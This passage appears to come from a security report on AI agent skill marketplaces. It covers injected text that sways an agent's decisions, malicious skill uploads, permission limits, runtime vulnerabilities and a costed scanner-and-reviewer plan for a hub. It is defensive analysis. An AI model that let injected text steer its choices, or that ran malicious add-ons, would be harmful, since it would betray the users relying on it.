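Here *q* is the user's request, *d* is the material the agent reads, *δ* is irrelevant text added to *d*, and *J* is the agent's decision, which should be the same with or without the added text. An agent can break this condition without opening a forbidden file or contacting a forbidden server, for example by recommending a worse product because of the added text. Qu and colleagues examined 11 existing defences and found that none covers all four properties.

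Limits also need accurate declarations, which few skills have today, and a malicious author can ask for broad access. Skills are hard to limit individually because the agent carries out their instructions itself. If six skills are active and only one may use the network, the agent program has to work out which skill prompted each request. If it instead gives the agent the combined permissions of all six, the limits become much weaker.

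The software that enforces the limits can also have flaws. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code. They point out that every part of such an agent runs with the user's full privileges, so a mistake in one part can undo the protection in another. Their best set of detection rules caught 75% of the 217 advisories held back for testing, but a person had to sort through the many warnings it produced.

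Vetting and limits work better together. If review stops 80% of malicious submissions and limits prevent harm from 80% of the rest, 4% still do harm, compared with 20% under either measure alone. The real figure would be higher than 4% because attackers would favour attacks that use permitted access. A hub with good limits should therefore focus its reviewers on submissions that have a legitimate need for sensitive access.

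### A hub with 500 submissions a day and five reviewers

If a hub receives 500 submissions each working day, including new versions, five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews have less than four minutes per submission, which isn't enough to read every one properly. This load is realistic, since ClawHub gained about 350 listings a day between March and June 2026, not counting updates.

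The hub could instead scan everything and allocate reviewers' time by risk. The plan below assumes that 0.3% of submissions are malicious and that the scanner is skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, with the error rates Yang and colleagues measured. The second row uses the share of listings that Pandey and colleagues found could both reach credentials and send data out. The other case counts and all the review times are assumptions.

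| Group | Per day | Automatic checks | Time per human review | Total reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the scanner | 33 | Scan and sandbox | 10 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| Not flagged, but able to reach credentials and send data out | 31 | Scan and sandbox | 20 minutes | 10.3 hours |
| New versions of the most popular listings | 5 | Scan and sandbox | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Random sample of the rest | 15 | Scan | 20 minutes | 5 hours |
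| Everything else | 416 | Scan | None | None |
| Appeals and user reports, on top of the 500 | 15 | New scan | 15 minutes | 3.8 hours |

This takes about 27 of the 30 hours. A person would review the first three groups before they are listed, while the other 431 submissions would go live after a clean scan. One sandbox running SkillDetonate could handle the 69 checks in about three hours.

Popular listings get extra attention because a mistake there reaches more people. On ClawHub, the top 1% of skills account for 21% of downloads. The random sample should find problems that the scanner misses. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. At that rate, a daily sample of 15 would include three or four such skills. The audit's pool of skills was small, and it defined concern broadly, so few of these would be malicious.

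The hub would receive about three malicious submissions every two days, and the scanner would miss roughly one every two weeks. Some of the missed submissions would still reach a reviewer because those agents can use credentials.

The plan fails if the scanner flags more than about 10% of submissions. At least one of ClawHub's three scanners flagged 39% of the skills that Xiong and Zhang compared. At that rate the hub would have 195 flags a day, which would take more than 32 hours to review. It would have to send human reviewers only the flags that the sandbox results support, and publish the other flagged submissions with a specific warning about what each one can do.

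Reviewers would cost far more than scans. At $100,000 a year each, the five reviewers would add about $4 to the cost of every submission, while the scan adds about a tenth of a cent. Charging authors $4 would cover the reviewers, but it could put off hobbyists and would do little to stop a serious attacker. At that price, the 386 malicious skills uploaded on the worst day of ClawHavoc would have cost $1,544. It would make more sense to charge companies for private catalogues, or to ask the firms that profit from the agents to pay for reviewing the add-ons.
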